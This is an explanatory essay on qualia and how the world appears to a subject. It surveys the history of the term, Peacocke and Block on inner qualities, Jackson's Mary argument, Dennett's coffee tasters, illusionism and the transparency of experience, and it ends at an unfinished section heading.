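# Qualia and the Subject's World: How Experience Feels and How the World Appears to Someone

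## What qualia are, and what is meant by a subject's world

Qualia (singular *quale*) are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, coffee tastes or a stubbed toe hurts. Experiences resemble or differ from one another in these qualities. To people with normal colour vision, for example, crimson looks more like vermilion than like turquoise. Philosophers use the broader term *phenomenal character* for everything about what an experience is like for the person who has it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia*, Michael Tye counts perceptions, bodily sensations such as itches and hunger, emotions and moods among the states that plainly have phenomenal character. Philosophers disagree about whether thinking has a phenomenal character of its own, apart from the inner voice and images that often accompany it.

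People seldom experience qualities one at a time, however. They encounter things that have uses, owners and prices, and other people who are busy with the same things. The world as it appears to one subject (a being that has experiences) is that subject's *world-perspective*. The philosophical question is whether felt qualities are parts of a person's world, something philosophers abstract from it, or something that could change while that world stayed the same.

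### One tomato, several perceivers

A ripe tomato lies on a market stall. The seller and a buyer both have normal colour vision and look at it in the same daylight. Suppose it looks the same red to both. To the seller it is stock that came in on Thursday and will be soft by Monday, while to the buyer it is supper. A second buyer, also shopping for supper, has a red-green colour deficiency, so some reds and greens that the others tell apart at a glance look much alike to him. He knows as well as the first buyer what tomatoes cost, what goes with them and how to ask for half a kilo.

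| | Same world | Different world |
|---|---|---|
| **Same colour quality** | Two buyers with normal colour vision, both planning supper | The seller and the buyer with normal colour vision |
| **Different colour quality** | The buyer with normal colour vision and the buyer with the deficiency | The seller and the buyer with the deficiency |

"Same" is a loose word along both sides of the table. No two shoppers have quite the same plans, but only what the tomato is for them matters here. Whether two experiences have the same quality depends on how finely one sorts them. Alex Byrne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, points out that an experience of crimson has one quale that an experience of vermilion lacks, and a more general one that both share with experiences of blood and fire engines. The seller's and the buyer's experiences could therefore share the general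 red quale but differ in the exact shade.

The colour-deficient buyer's case does not perfectly isolate a difference in quality either. If he cannot pick out the ripe fruit by eye, he will press it or ask, so the difference in colour makes a small difference to how he shops. Coriander is a stronger example. It tastes something like soap to a small percentage of people, a variation that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to genes for smell receptors. These people have little reason to see a bunch of coriander as an ingredient. Philosophers who want only the quality to differ have had to imagine a case, the inverted spectrum, in which two people's colour qualities are systematically swapped although both name and sort colours alike.

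The top right-hand cell is also open to doubt because someone who thinks that looking good to eat is part of how a tomato looks will deny that the tomato looks just the same to the seller and the buyer. The table sorts descriptions of cases, and some of these descriptions may not fit any possible pair of people.

Two other notions describe the buyer's state of mind without mentioning how it feels. Its *functional role* is what typically causes it and what it causes. Light from ripe fruit causes it, and it leads the buyer to believe that the tomato is ripe and to reach for it. Its *representational content* is how it represents things, which may be accurate or inaccurate. If the object on the stall is a ball of white wax under a red lamp, the buyer's experience represents the shape accurately but the colour inaccurately. Much of the argument about qualia concerns whether they are anything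 more than role and content.

### How the word entered philosophy

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, brought "quale" into philosophy in 1866 and used it broadly. Crane (2000), in *The origins of qualia*, quotes Peirce on "a peculiar quale to every day and every week", and on another that belongs to the whole of a person's consciousness. Crane also dates that sentence to 1866, but it probably comes from a much later manuscript on what Peirce called quale-consciousness. A quale of this sort characterises a stretch of someone's life, so it is closer to a world-perspective than to the experience of a patch of red.

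In *Can Pragmatists Believe in Qualia?*, Champagne (2016) describes how Peirce asked readers to consider a feeling of red and nothing else, then warned that "nobody really is in a state of feeling, pure and simple". On Champagne's reading, a logical operation can separate a quality from its surroundings in thought, but no experiment could isolate it.

In a chapter on the word's early history, Keeley finds that "quale", "qualia" and even "quales" appeared regularly in philosophy and psychology from the 1870s into the early twentieth century. But the technical use goes back chiefly to *Mind and the World Order* (1929) by C. I. Lewis, who had studied at Harvard under William James.

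Lewis divided experience into what is simply there for the mind, "the given", and the interpretation that the mind adds to it. A person's interests and concepts change the interpretation but not the given. Qualia are the recognisable qualities of the given, such as redness or loudness. They can recur, so today's red may be the same quale as yesterday's. But they are not properties of physical objects, because a thing with one constant colour produces many different colour qualia as the circumstances change. Lewis also thought that no one can describe a quale directly. A speaker can only say when it occurs and what it goes with, in phrases such as "looks like". In a passage Crane quotes, Lewis concluded that if another quale could replace the first in a person's experience, with all its relations left intact, "no social interest or interest of action" would be affected.

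If qualia are not properties of tomatoes, something else must have them. Crane argues that Lewis's answer is nearly the same as the *sense-data* of British philosophers of the period. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sense-datum is the bearer of the qualities of which a perceiver is immediately aware, and awareness of it somehow mediates the perception of physical objects. H. H. Price introduced the idea in 1932 with the example of a tomato. Looking at one, Price could doubt whether it was a tomato or painted wax, and even whether any material thing was there, but not that something red, round and somewhat bulgy was present. Showing that the red thing is non-physical takes a further argument, which Crane keeps separate: the experience could have been just the same without any tomato, every experience has an object, and so the object of the experience cannot be the tomato.

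Most philosophers later gave up sense-data but kept talking of qualia, and the word's meaning changed. Lewis had used it for properties of what a person is aware of, but it came to mean properties of the person's experience. According to Crane, explicit interest in how qualia bear on the relation between mind and body began with a 1958 essay by the philosopher Herbert Feigl.

### Four senses, and what a denial amounts to

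Present usage still reflects this history. Tye distinguishes four senses of the word. In the broadest sense, qualia are the qualities that a person notices when attending to what an experience is like, and that together make up its phenomenal character. Tye thinks the existence of qualia in this sense is difficult to deny, and takes it for granted.

The narrower senses each add some theory. In Lewis's tradition, qualia are features of sense-data, and Tye explains the idea by comparing experience with a painting of a dalmatian. A viewer can notice the dog, and can also notice the colours and shapes of the blobs of paint. If seeing a tomato were like viewing an inner, non-physical picture of one, qualia would correspond to the paint. Few philosophers now believe in such pictures, but the tradition has not quite disappeared. *A Theory of Sense-Data* (2024) revives the term "sense-data" for neural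 states through which people perceive, but denies that people perceive the states themselves.

In what Tye takes to be perhaps the most common recent usage, qualia are intrinsic features of the experience itself, not of an inner picture. An intrinsic feature is one that a thing has purely by being the way it is. An object's mass is intrinsic in this sense, whereas its weight depends on gravity. Qualia so defined are open to introspection, can vary while what the experience represents stays the same, and alone determine its phenomenal character. Tye lists Thomas Nagel, Christopher Peacocke and Ned Block among the philosophers who believe in them. The definition leaves open whether qualia are physical.

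Daniel Dennett uses the term "qualia" even more narrowly, to mean something intrinsic, non-physical and impossible to put into words, about which the person who has it cannot be mistaken. He defined the notion this way in order to reject it.

So "there are no qualia" may be a modest claim or a startling one, depending on what "qualia" means. One philosopher might think that the look of a tomato consists wholly in the experience's presenting it as red, round and within reach. She rejects sense-data, intrinsic features beyond the experience's content, and anything ineffable, but she still agrees that the tomato looks some way to her. Tye's own position is of this type. Another philosopher might hold that experiences do have intrinsic features beyond their content, and that these are features of the brain. She accepts qualia in the common recent sense but not in Dennett's.

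Crane finds the same pattern in the older dispute about sense-data. Some philosophers thought sense-data undeniable because they meant only that experience always presents the perceiver with something, while others could not find any because they were looking for peculiar non-physical objects. Byrne judges that much of the apparent disagreement about qualia is likewise terminological, and that seems right. But two philosophers who accept the common recent definition can still disagree about whether anything satisfies it.

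Writers also differ over what a quale is a quality *of*. Byrne notes that Fred Dretske, who explains qualia as the ways objects appear, counts the tomato's own red among them. Peter Hacker, in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*, accuses the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio of shifting the sense of the word by giving the blueness of the sky as an example of a quale, since blueness belongs to the sky, if to anything, and not to the experience of seeing it. Hacker also argues that most experiences have no feel at all, since a person who walks past a lamp post and then a postbox finds neither of them delightful or disgusting. This is a fair observation about likes and dislikes, but a quale in the broad sense need not be either, and a tomato can still look red to a buyer who is indifferent to it.

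Anthropologists use the word "qualia" differently. Dennett's definition makes qualia private, but Harkness (2020), in *Qualia*, uses the word for sensuous qualities that a culture produces and its members share. For example, the language of wine tasting helps to create the flavours that tasters use it to identify.

### What it is like, and for whom

Nagel's 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* popularized the phrase "what it is like". Nagel wrote that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if "there is something it ...", and added that this is "something it is like for the organism". He means how having the experience is for the subject, not what other experience it resembles. Hacker thinks the phrase is ungrammatical but agrees that this is what Nagel means.

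Nagel's formula has two parts. "What it is like" concerns the quality of an experience, which changes when the buyer stops looking at the tomato and bites into a lemon. The part of phenomenal character that changes in this way is *qualitative character*. "For the organism" adds that the experience is somebody's, which stays the same because both experiences are hers. Many later writers use *subjective character*, or for-me-ness, only for this constant part, whereas Nagel and Tye use "subjective character" for what an experience is like in general.

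The two halves lead to different questions about the stall. Whether the seller and the buyer see the same red is a question about quality. Even if they see exactly the same shade, there are still two experiences, his and hers.

### Four things called a perspective

The word "perspective" can mean at least four things, and the seller's and the buyer's perspectives on the tomato differ in more than one of these senses.

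In the simplest sense, a point of view is a vantage point in space. The seller, behind the crate, sees the stalk, while the buyer, in front, sees the smooth side. If they change places, each sees what the other saw. A security camera over the stall also has a vantage point, but we need not suppose that there is anything it is like to be the camera.

An experience is also given to someone, as the "for" in Nagel's formula expresses. The buyer has her experience of the tomato, and the seller does not have it, no matter where he stands. A twinge in her knee is hers in the same way, although it does not show her anything from an angle.

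The presence of a world to someone involves more than this. The tomato appears to the buyer on a stall, in a street that continues behind her, rather than as an isolated red expanse. Around it are things that were there before she came and that she could turn round and look at. They all belong to one surrounding world, which is present to her. Philosophers disagree about whether such presence is anything more than a great many experiences being given to her.

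Finally, a perspective may be a practical and social world, in which the tomato counts as stock or supper. The buyer can walk round the counter and see the stalk, but moving there doesn't make her a trader. Nor does the seller's perspective depend on what he sees, since the tomato is still something he has to sell by Monday even when his eyes are shut.

An argument about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. Two people cannot stand in exactly the same spot at the same moment, and the buyer cannot have the seller's experiences, but neither fact implies that each of them lives in a private world. The term *lifeworld* (German *Lebenswelt*) can wrongly suggest that they do. It means the familiar world of everyday life, in which people are at home before anyone theorizes about it, and on which the sciences depend. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the study of experience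 as people live through it, made the term well known in *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology* (1936).

Husserl's lifeworld is shared, though each subject has their own world-perspective on it. People find it already there, as a world for everyone, in which they live with one another. At a market stall, the same tomato is stock to the seller and supper to the buyer. The seller puts the ripest fruit at the front because he knows what people cook, and the buyer offers less than the marked price because she knows that it will not keep. Each understands what the tomato is to the other, and without that understanding there could be no sale. Each person has a home region within the lifeworld, familiar from upbringing and work, but other people can learn their way around it, as the buyer would if she took a job on the stall.

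Sense-data were supposed to differ in this respect. Crane recounts that G. E. Moore, who introduced the term into philosophy, held in lectures of 1910–11 that two people can see the same object but never sense the same sense-datum. On that view, the seller and the buyer sense two separate red patches, however closely the patches match, while the tomato and its price are there for both.

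## Qualia as inner qualities of experience, and the case for denying them

A philosopher can give up sense-data and still accept qualia in the common recent sense, as inner qualities intrinsic to the experience itself. *Intentionality and Qualia* traces the current debate about them to Christopher Peacocke, who in 1983 described them as features of experience that are not about anything. He looked for everyday cases in which these features and the content of the experience vary independently.

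### Two trees and mental paint

Two equally tall trees stand beside a straight road, one a hundred yards away and the other two hundred. They also look equally tall, in that someone who took the experience at face value would judge their heights to be about the same. Yet the nearer tree takes up more of the visual field. If each tree is ten yards high, the nearer one fills an angle of about 5.7 degrees at the eye and the farther one about 2.9 degrees.

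Peacocke, who gave this example in *Sense and Content* (1983), argued that the difference is as much a part of the experience as the sameness. The experience presents the trees as equal in height, so the difference cannot lie in the height it presents. It does present one tree as farther away, but a person could learn that from a map, without either tree filling more of their visual field. Peacocke concluded that experiences have "sensational" properties alongside their representational ones. He also gave a reverse case, in which a wire cube can seem to have one face in front and then, a moment later, the opposite face. The experience now presents the cube differently, but something about how the wires look has stayed the same.

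Philosophers who explain phenomenal character by content can explain the example of the trees well. The nearer tree fills a larger angle from where the viewer stands. Anyone can check this by holding out a thumb, and an experience could be inaccurate about it. So the experience may present the trees as equal in height and also as filling different angles from the viewer's position. Peacocke objected that people can have this experience without any concept of a visual angle. Tye and others reply that an experience can present a property for which the perceiver has no concept, as when a child sees an exact shade of red. If they are right, the difference between the trees comes from the viewer's position relative to the road, not from an inner quality of the experience.

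Ned Block's "mental paint" is harder to reject. Tye's painting of a dalmatian had both a subject and blobs of paint. Block thinks experiences have something like the paint, but he gives up the idea that anyone looks at an inner picture. An artist can show that a tomato is red by using red pigment, or by drawing it in black ink and adding a caption. Both pictures represent a red tomato, but with different materials. Block thinks that experiences likewise have felt properties through which they represent colours and shapes. Unlike Peacocke's sensational properties, mental paint represents something, but its felt quality does not consist in what it represents, just as the redness of pigment does not consist in what the artist depicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* notes that Block defines qualia as properties that are neither functional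 nor intentional (about something).

Block's best-known arguments use imagined colour swaps, but in *Attention and Mental Paint* he also appeals to effects of attention. In 2004 Marisa Carrasco and colleagues asked people to keep their eyes on a central point while two striped patches appeared briefly, one on either side. A small cue beforehand drew their attention to one side. The attended patch looked higher in contrast, so that an attended patch of 22 per cent contrast looked like an unattended one of 28 per cent. Block argues that a patch looks different with and without attention, but neither look is more accurate than the other. If both are accurate, two experiences can differ in how the patch looks without either misrepresenting its contrast, so the look seems to involve more than what the experience represents.

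*Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* defends representationalism by arguing that anyone who accepts that attention alters appearances in this way faces the same dilemma, so the finding is no special reason to give up representationalism. In later work, Block argues instead that if representation were the basis of what perceiving is like, unattended vision at the edge of the visual field should represent things less precisely than attended vision at the centre, and he cites evidence that it does not. These arguments rest on disputed standards for when an experience counts as accurate, and I don't expect them to persuade a convinced opponent.

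Hallucination is sometimes thought to support the case for qualia. A hallucinated tomato can seem exactly like a real one, and the simplest explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, is that the two experiences share their phenomenal character. But they could also share a content, that something red and round lies ahead, which is true in one case and false in the other. Moods are harder to explain by content. Depression and elation that come over someone for no reason feel very different, but neither seems to be about anything.

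### Mary's first tomato

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Frank Jackson (1982) asks whether science could ever state everything about an experience. He imagines a man called Fred who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. Someone then blindfolds him and shuffles the tomatoes, and when the blindfold comes off, he sorts them into the same two groups. Fred explains that he sees two colours where other people see only red, and that the two are as different as yellow and blue. Jackson argues that scientists could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like.

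The same paper introduces Mary, a brilliant scientist who lives in a black-and-white room and studies colour vision through a black-and-white monitor. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes. Then she goes outside and sees one. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
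2. She does not know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them when she leaves.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

"Physical" here includes completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, as well as the functional roles of people's mental states. If the argument works, it refutes physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. The argument refers to other people because a physicalist can accept that Mary could not have known facts about her own first experience of red before it happened. Jackson's point is that other people's experiences had a feature all along that was obvious to them and unknown to her.

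The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates two steps that Mary takes at once. In her version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Marianna moves from her black-and-white surroundings to a place with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas and no pictures of the sky. She now knows what several colours are like, but when she is shown four coloured slides, she cannot tell which one matches how a clear sky looks to other people. She learns that only when she goes outdoors, and this later discovery concerns other people's experiences.

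In a 2022 survey, 82 per cent of respondents shared Jackson's intuition that Mary, in her room, would not know what it is like to see red. Dennett thinks people who share this intuition have failed to imagine how much she knows. He says that if her captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice that it was the wrong colour. Many physicalists instead grant that Mary gains something but deny that she learns a new fact.

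According to David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, Mary gains the abilities to recognize red by sight, remember it and imagine it, and a person can gain such abilities without having been ignorant of any fact. Jackson replies that scepticism about other minds might lead Mary to worry whether other people's experiences are like hers. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so her worry must be about something other than her abilities.

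Other critics argue that knowing what an experience is like is distinct from having an ability. Tye argues that someone staring at a rose knows what that exact shade is like, even if she could not tell it from a neighbouring shade a minute later or call it up in imagination. Earl Conee describes the opposite case. Martha has never seen cherry red but is good at visualizing intermediate shades, and someone tells her that it lies midway between burgundy red and fire red. She can imagine it, but until she does so she does not know what it is like. Tye's example is more damaging because people routinely see far more shades than they can remember.

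A more popular reply appeals to *phenomenal concepts*, ways of thinking about a kind of experience that a person acquires by having it. In her room, Mary thinks of the experience of red in neuroscientific terms. Outside, she can also think of it as "this". She now has a new thought about a fact she already knew. Similarly, someone might know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. Mary seems to have discovered a further fact because she could not have reasoned her way from the scientific concept to the phenomenal one.

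People can think of Venus in two ways because it has two properties, being visible in the morning and being visible in the evening. If Mary's two concepts work like that, the phenomenal one picks out her experience by a second property, which opponents of physicalism will say is non-physical. Brian Loar answered that a phenomenal concept refers to the experience directly, not through a further property. His critics doubt that this explains how fully the quality seems present to someone thinking about it. Philosophers have no agreed theory of phenomenal concepts, and Tye, who once relied on such concepts, later argued that there are no such concepts.

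Jackson later rejected the argument. In 1982 he had held that qualia have no effects on the physical world. But if so, Mary would say "so that's what red is like" whether or not her experience had the quale, and it is hard to see how anyone could know about qualia. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he denies that Mary learns anything new about how things are. He came to think that to have an experience is to represent objective properties in a distinctive way, which physical science can explain.

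Even if we accept the original argument, it does not establish the inner qualities that Peacocke and Block describe. Mary may learn what it is like for a thing to look red, but looking red may consist entirely in a way of presenting things. The argument concludes that physical science leaves out some truth, and that truth need not concern a feature of experience separate from its content.

Jackson's story about Mary is also not about having a perspective. When Fred sees his special colour, he knows how the experience differs from seeing ordinary red, and he knows that he himself is having it. If other people received Fred's optical system after his death, they would find out about the colour. They would still not know what it is like to be Fred, because they are not him, and Jackson thinks physicalists and their opponents should agree on this.

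A person can lack knowledge about themselves without missing any fact about the qualities of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam and knows that John is in Amsterdam, but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. Mary, by contrast, knows who and where she is while still in her room. Her experience gains new qualities when she goes outside, but a world was already present to her in the room, with books, lectures and work, though few colours.

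### The coffee tasters

The verb in the title of Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) comes from a joke dictionary, where to "quine" is to resolutely deny the existence of something real or significant. Dennett accepts that conscious experience exists and has properties, but he denies that any of these properties are qualia in his narrow sense, with the traditional marks of being ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible.

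Some philosophers reply that they mean something more modest by "qualia". Sydney Shoemaker, for example, defined qualia as the qualitative or phenomenal features by which experiences resemble and differ from each other. Dennett answers that this definition depends on what "phenomenal" means. Some of his visual states resemble each other in making him think about going to bed. He can notice this by introspection, and it is not part of what the states represent. If it does not count as phenomenal, he asks why not, and he suspects that any answer will lead back to the four traditional marks.

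His main example concerns two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, whose job is to keep the flavour constant. Both loved the coffee when they started, and neither likes it now. Chase says the coffee tastes just as it did six years ago, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perceptual system.

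Either man could be mistaken. Chase's qualia may have changed too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same and he flattered himself about his sophistication. Sanborn may be nostalgic, like someone who returns to a childhood classroom and finds the desks too small. Or the taste and the standards may both have changed a little for each man.

Tests could help with extreme cases. If Chase cannot recognize a coffee in a blind tasting when only minutes separate the sips, nobody should trust his comparison across six years. If doctors found a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue, that would lend his story some support. But what a taster says or does depends on both the quale and his reaction to it. When both have changed slightly, his behaviour will not reveal how much each contributed, and Dennett argues that introspection will not either.

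Dennett then imagines that surgeons cross Chase's taste connections, so that sugar tastes salty. Chase gradually adapts until he talks and eats just as he did before. Perhaps sugar has come to taste sweet again, or perhaps it still tastes salty and his memory of how it used to taste has changed to match. Chase cannot tell which. Physiologists could trace every step from tongue to speech and still not know whether the quale comes before or after the comparison with memory. Chase does know that he used to like the coffee and now does not. Dennett concludes that Chase can only theorize about what has stayed constant, much as a man who feels feverish may or may not have a temperature.

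So if a quale is separate from a person's reactions to it, he can't tell directly whether it has changed. Chase's wife suggests a view that avoids this problem, which is that adding the dislike changes the experience. Experienced beer drinkers often say something similar when they claim that they would never have gone on drinking beer if it still tasted the way their first sip did. But if liking a taste helps make it the taste it is, the taste depends on a relation to the drinker's attitudes, so it is not intrinsic.

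A defender of qualia can accept much of this. On the common recent definition, qualia are open to introspection, but the subject need not remember them reliably over six years. Chase may know how the coffee tastes now and have forgotten how it used to taste. Dennett replies that such knowledge is empty if Chase cannot tell from it whether he is in Sanborn's position. That seems too quick, since Chase can tell that the coffee tastes more like burnt toast than like lemonade. Dennett would call this an ability to discriminate, and would see no need for an intrinsic quality behind it.

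The beer drinkers create more trouble for the traditional picture, and so does another of Dennett's examples, in which a pill cures him of his loathing for cauliflower. He grants that cauliflower still tastes roughly as it did, but he cannot say whether the taste is exactly the same now that he enjoys it. As with Byrne's crimson and vermilion, the answer depends on how finely one sorts tastes. The example counts against the idea that a quale is one definite item to which liking or disliking is added, but not against the broader claim that cauliflower tastes some way to him.

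Dennett also explains why experiences seem to have qualities that nobody can describe. In an old spy trick, two agents each carry half of a torn Jello box. The torn edge is so intricate that no description could replace it, and the practical way to specify one half's shape is to point to the other. People's senses likewise respond to complicated properties that people can identify only by those responses. Training can change that. Someone who plucks the low string of a guitar may hear one plain, guitarish sound. If she then plucks it while touching it lightly at the octave fret, she isolates a higher note, which she can afterward hear within the sound of the open string.

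### A world made of reports

If Chase is no authority on what has changed in him, a psychologist needs a way to use his testimony without simply believing it. Dennett's method for this is *heterophenomenology*, the study of another person's experience from outside. Dan Zahavi, a Danish philosopher who works on phenomenology, describes the method in *Killing the straw man* (2007). Researchers record what a subject says and does, treat the sounds he makes as statements that express beliefs, and ask him to clarify anything ambiguous. They then compile an account of everything he apparently wants to say about his experience. This account describes his *heterophenomenological world*, the world as it appears to him.

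Researchers stay neutral about whether anything in this world is real, as a reader does with a novel or an anthropologist does with a people's gods. Chase's heterophenomenological world includes a coffee flavour that has not changed since he joined the company. The researchers record that he believes in it, then look for something in his brain and behaviour that corresponds to what he describes. If they find a good match, they have discovered what he was talking about; otherwise, he was wrong.

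This method retains much of what a world-perspective includes. A heterophenomenologist who interviewed the seller and the buyer would learn that the tomato is stock to the seller and supper to the buyer, that it looks red to both, and that the buyer finds it more appetizing. Qualia appear in the record only as things that people believe in. Dennett holds that nothing important is missing, because the record will include any experience a person believes he has, and an experience he does not believe he has will mean nothing to him.

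Zahavi objects that Dennett moves from neutrality to denial. Heterophenomenology takes no view on whether there are experiences, so it cannot by itself show that there are none, yet Dennett goes on to say that there is no real seeming beyond the judgement that things seem a certain way. The criticism is fair, because heterophenomenology is a way to collect evidence that researchers who believe in qualia can use too. Rejecting qualia requires a separate argument that nothing in the best explanation of people's reports would count as qualia.

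### Illusionism

Keith Frankish supplied such an argument in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). He holds that experiences only seem to have phenomenal properties. When the buyer looks at the tomato, her brain enters a state that carries information about its colour and prepares her to react. Introspection gives her a simplified and distorted picture of that state, in which it has a vivid, private quality that is hard to describe. Frankish calls the physical property that produces this picture *quasi-phenomenal*. On this account, the buyer correctly notices that something is going on in her but mistakes its nature. A theory of consciousness then has to explain how the illusion arises, not how a brain could produce real qualia.

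Jackson's change of mind illustrates the main argument for the view. Suppose neuroscientists could use brain processes alone to explain why people talk about qualia and find them so puzzling. People would then make the same claims whether or not qualia existed, so those claims would be poor evidence for qualia. The argument doesn't apply to someone who identifies qualia with some of those brain processes, because the explanation would then involve qualia. It is strongest against anyone who thinks, as Jackson did in 1982, that qualia have no physical effects.

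Illusionism has a weak and a strong form. Weak illusionists say only that experiences lack intrinsic, private or ineffable qualities, a claim many ordinary representationalists would accept. Strong illusionists deny that there are qualia even in the broadest sense. Tye finds passages in Frankish that support each reading and concludes that Frankish holds the strong view, which Tye considers hard to take seriously. Dennett also defended this view in work from 2019 and 2020, and compared qualia to Santa Claus.

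In 2021, François Kammerer tried to explain why illusionism sounds absurd. People readily accept that a straight stick can look bent in water, but they find it almost impossible to believe that their own pain only seems to hurt. Roughly, he proposes that this is because introspection represents an experience as something that cannot seem to be present without being present. If so, people would find illusionism incredible even if it were true. Their incredulity therefore wouldn't refute illusionism, but Kammerer's explanation gives no reason to accept it either.

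Bayne (2026) has since raised a milder doubt in *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?*. He asks whether "phenomenal consciousness", Block's term for states that it feels like something to be in, is a good scientific concept. He cites a 1988 paper in which the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had no word for it. He adds that these languages had no word for quarks either, so the lack of a word doesn't settle whether the concept is a good one. But "consciousness" may still lump together states that science ought to separate, even if tomatoes look some way to everyone who sees them.

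### Seeming, and what phenomenologists describe

The most common reply to illusionism is that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. Zahavi takes this reply from Galen Strawson, who says that the felt character of pain is what it seems to be. If it seems to someone that he is in agony, then he is in agony, and he does not need a brain scan to confirm it.

Illusionists answer that "seems" is ambiguous. It may seem to an investor that a share price will fall, and this requires no particular feeling, only that the investor is inclined to judge that it will. Illusionists say that qualia seem to exist in a similar sense. Strawson's reply depends on the premise that this seeming is felt, which they deny, so it does not show that they contradict themselves.

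Illusionists still have to account for the difference between judging and seeing. If someone tells the colour-deficient buyer which tomato is ripe and red, he may be as sure of its colour as the other buyer is, but it still does not look to him as it looks to her, so confident judgement is evidently not enough. An illusionist can point to the many finer reactions that her eyes make possible and his do not, such as picking the tomato out of a crate at a glance. The two sides mainly disagree about whether all these reactions together would amount to the tomato's looking red to her, or would leave out how it looks. I think Strawson has the stronger case about pain, at least, because an account on which nothing hurts leaves out what it set out to explain.

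Zahavi's own objection is that Dennett misdescribes a rival to heterophenomenology. Dennett treats the phenomenology of Husserl and his followers as a kind of introspection, in which a solitary thinker shuts out the world and inspects private objects. Heterophenomenology would look attractive if that were the only alternative, but Zahavi points out that Husserl, Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty all denied practising introspection. Husserl's method depends on the *epoché*, a suspension of everyday assumptions that does not exclude the world. The phenomenologist stops taking the world's reality for granted in order to study how things appear to someone. Zahavi adds that phenomenologists have no interest in qualia understood as private, ineffable and infallibly known data, so they agree with Dennett on that point.

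Zahavi also argues that Dennett's method relies on the first-person understanding it is meant to do without. Researchers can interpret a subject's words as a report of pain only if they know from their own lives what pain is. He adds that people's mistakes about their experiences do not justify neutrality about whether they have any, just as doctors do not become neutral about whether breast cancer exists because mammograms sometimes mislead.

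The historical correction shows that one can take experience seriously without looking for inner objects. Zahavi says that when people are asked how tasting wine differs from tasting water, they pay attention to the wine and the water rather than looking inward. The correction does not prove that there are qualia, and an illusionist could accept all of it.

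## Qualitative character as the way the world is perceived to be

If people compare the tastes of wine and water by attending to the drinks, perhaps the tastes belong to the drinks, or at least to the way the drinks appear. Likewise, the red the buyer experiences when she looks at the tomato may simply be the tomato's redness. Describing how her experience feels would then be describing how part of the world appears to her, and neither could change without the other. Philosophers have developed this idea in two ways. *Representationalists* explain how an experience feels by how it represents things as being, while *relationists* explain it by the things themselves, which they take to be parts of the experience.

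### Looking for the experience and finding the tree

In *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, Gilbert Harman (1990) describes Eloise, a woman looking at a tree. She experiences the colours as features of the tree and its surroundings, not as features of her experience. Harman asks readers to look at a tree and try to attend to intrinsic features of their experience. He predicts that they will find only features of the tree, including its position relative to them.

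Dretske and Tye make the same observation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye asks the reader to imagine a round patch of red paint on a white wall. Someone attends to the patch, and then to her experience of it. The second time, she is aware that she is having an experience, but the qualities she finds are still the redness and roundness of the patch. Philosophers call experience *transparent* because she seems to see through it to the patch. Tye thinks the same holds if she is hallucinating the patch.

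Harman defended functionalism, the view that a mental state's functional role makes it the state it is. Critics had objected that people are directly aware of intrinsic features of their experiences, and that a description of functional roles leaves these features out. Harman replied that the critics had confused properties of the thing experienced with properties of the experience. When Eloise sees green leaves, the green she is aware of is a property of the leaves, not of her experience.

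The observation supports a modest conclusion about introspection. When people examine an ordinary visual experience, they notice no qualities that seem to them to belong to the experience rather than to what they see. A much stronger conclusion is that experiences have no such qualities, and that how an experience feels consists entirely in the qualities it presents things as having.

G. E. Moore's views show how different these conclusions are. He remarked that anyone who tries to introspect a sensation of blue sees only the blue, and that "the other element is as if it were diaphanous". But he also believed in sense-data, so he could accept that introspection always leads to something blue while denying that the blue thing was a physical object.

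Block's reply also targets the stronger conclusion. He agrees that the more someone concentrates on seeing a tomato, the more she attends to the tomato's redness. But she also knows by introspection what it is like to see red. If what it is like is an intrinsic property of her experience, she is aware of an intrinsic property, whether or not she recognizes it as one. Similarly, someone looking at a glass of water is looking at H₂O, although she could not discover its chemistry by looking. Block thinks we need a theory to determine what kind of property she is aware of, because she cannot tell by introspection.

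He adds that people can be aware of things they are not attending to. When a refrigerator stops humming, someone may realize that she had been hearing it for some time. If she closes her eyes in daylight, she may find it easy to attend to her experience, since there is no obvious object to attend to instead.

In *The Argument from Diaphanousness*, Daniel Stoljar finds these last two points less damaging than Block does. Whether experiences with closed eyes represent anything is itself in dispute, and a defender of qualia would want to find them in seeing colours too. But Stoljar also thinks the argument against qualia fails. Its premise is that people become aware of features of their experience by attending to objects, and its conclusion is that they are not directly aware of those features. Stoljar knows there is a filing cabinet in his office because he looks at it, and this is a standard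 example of direct knowledge because he does not work it out from some other fact. His knowledge of his own experience could be direct too, even if he looks at the cabinet whenever he thinks about the experience.

Stoljar also compares seeing with very vivid imagining. Suppose someone could visualize exactly the scene in front of her. The same things would be presented in both cases, but she could still tell seeing from imagining, partly because only seeing would incline her to believe that the scene was there. So she must learn something through introspection about her experience itself, as well as about what it presents. In *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*, Brian Loar holds that normal visual experience is transparent when people attend to it in one way, and that they can pick out its qualia when they attend to it in another.

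Transparency therefore does not refute qualia. It does make trouble for anyone who thinks that a quick look inward is enough to find them.

### Felt quality as content

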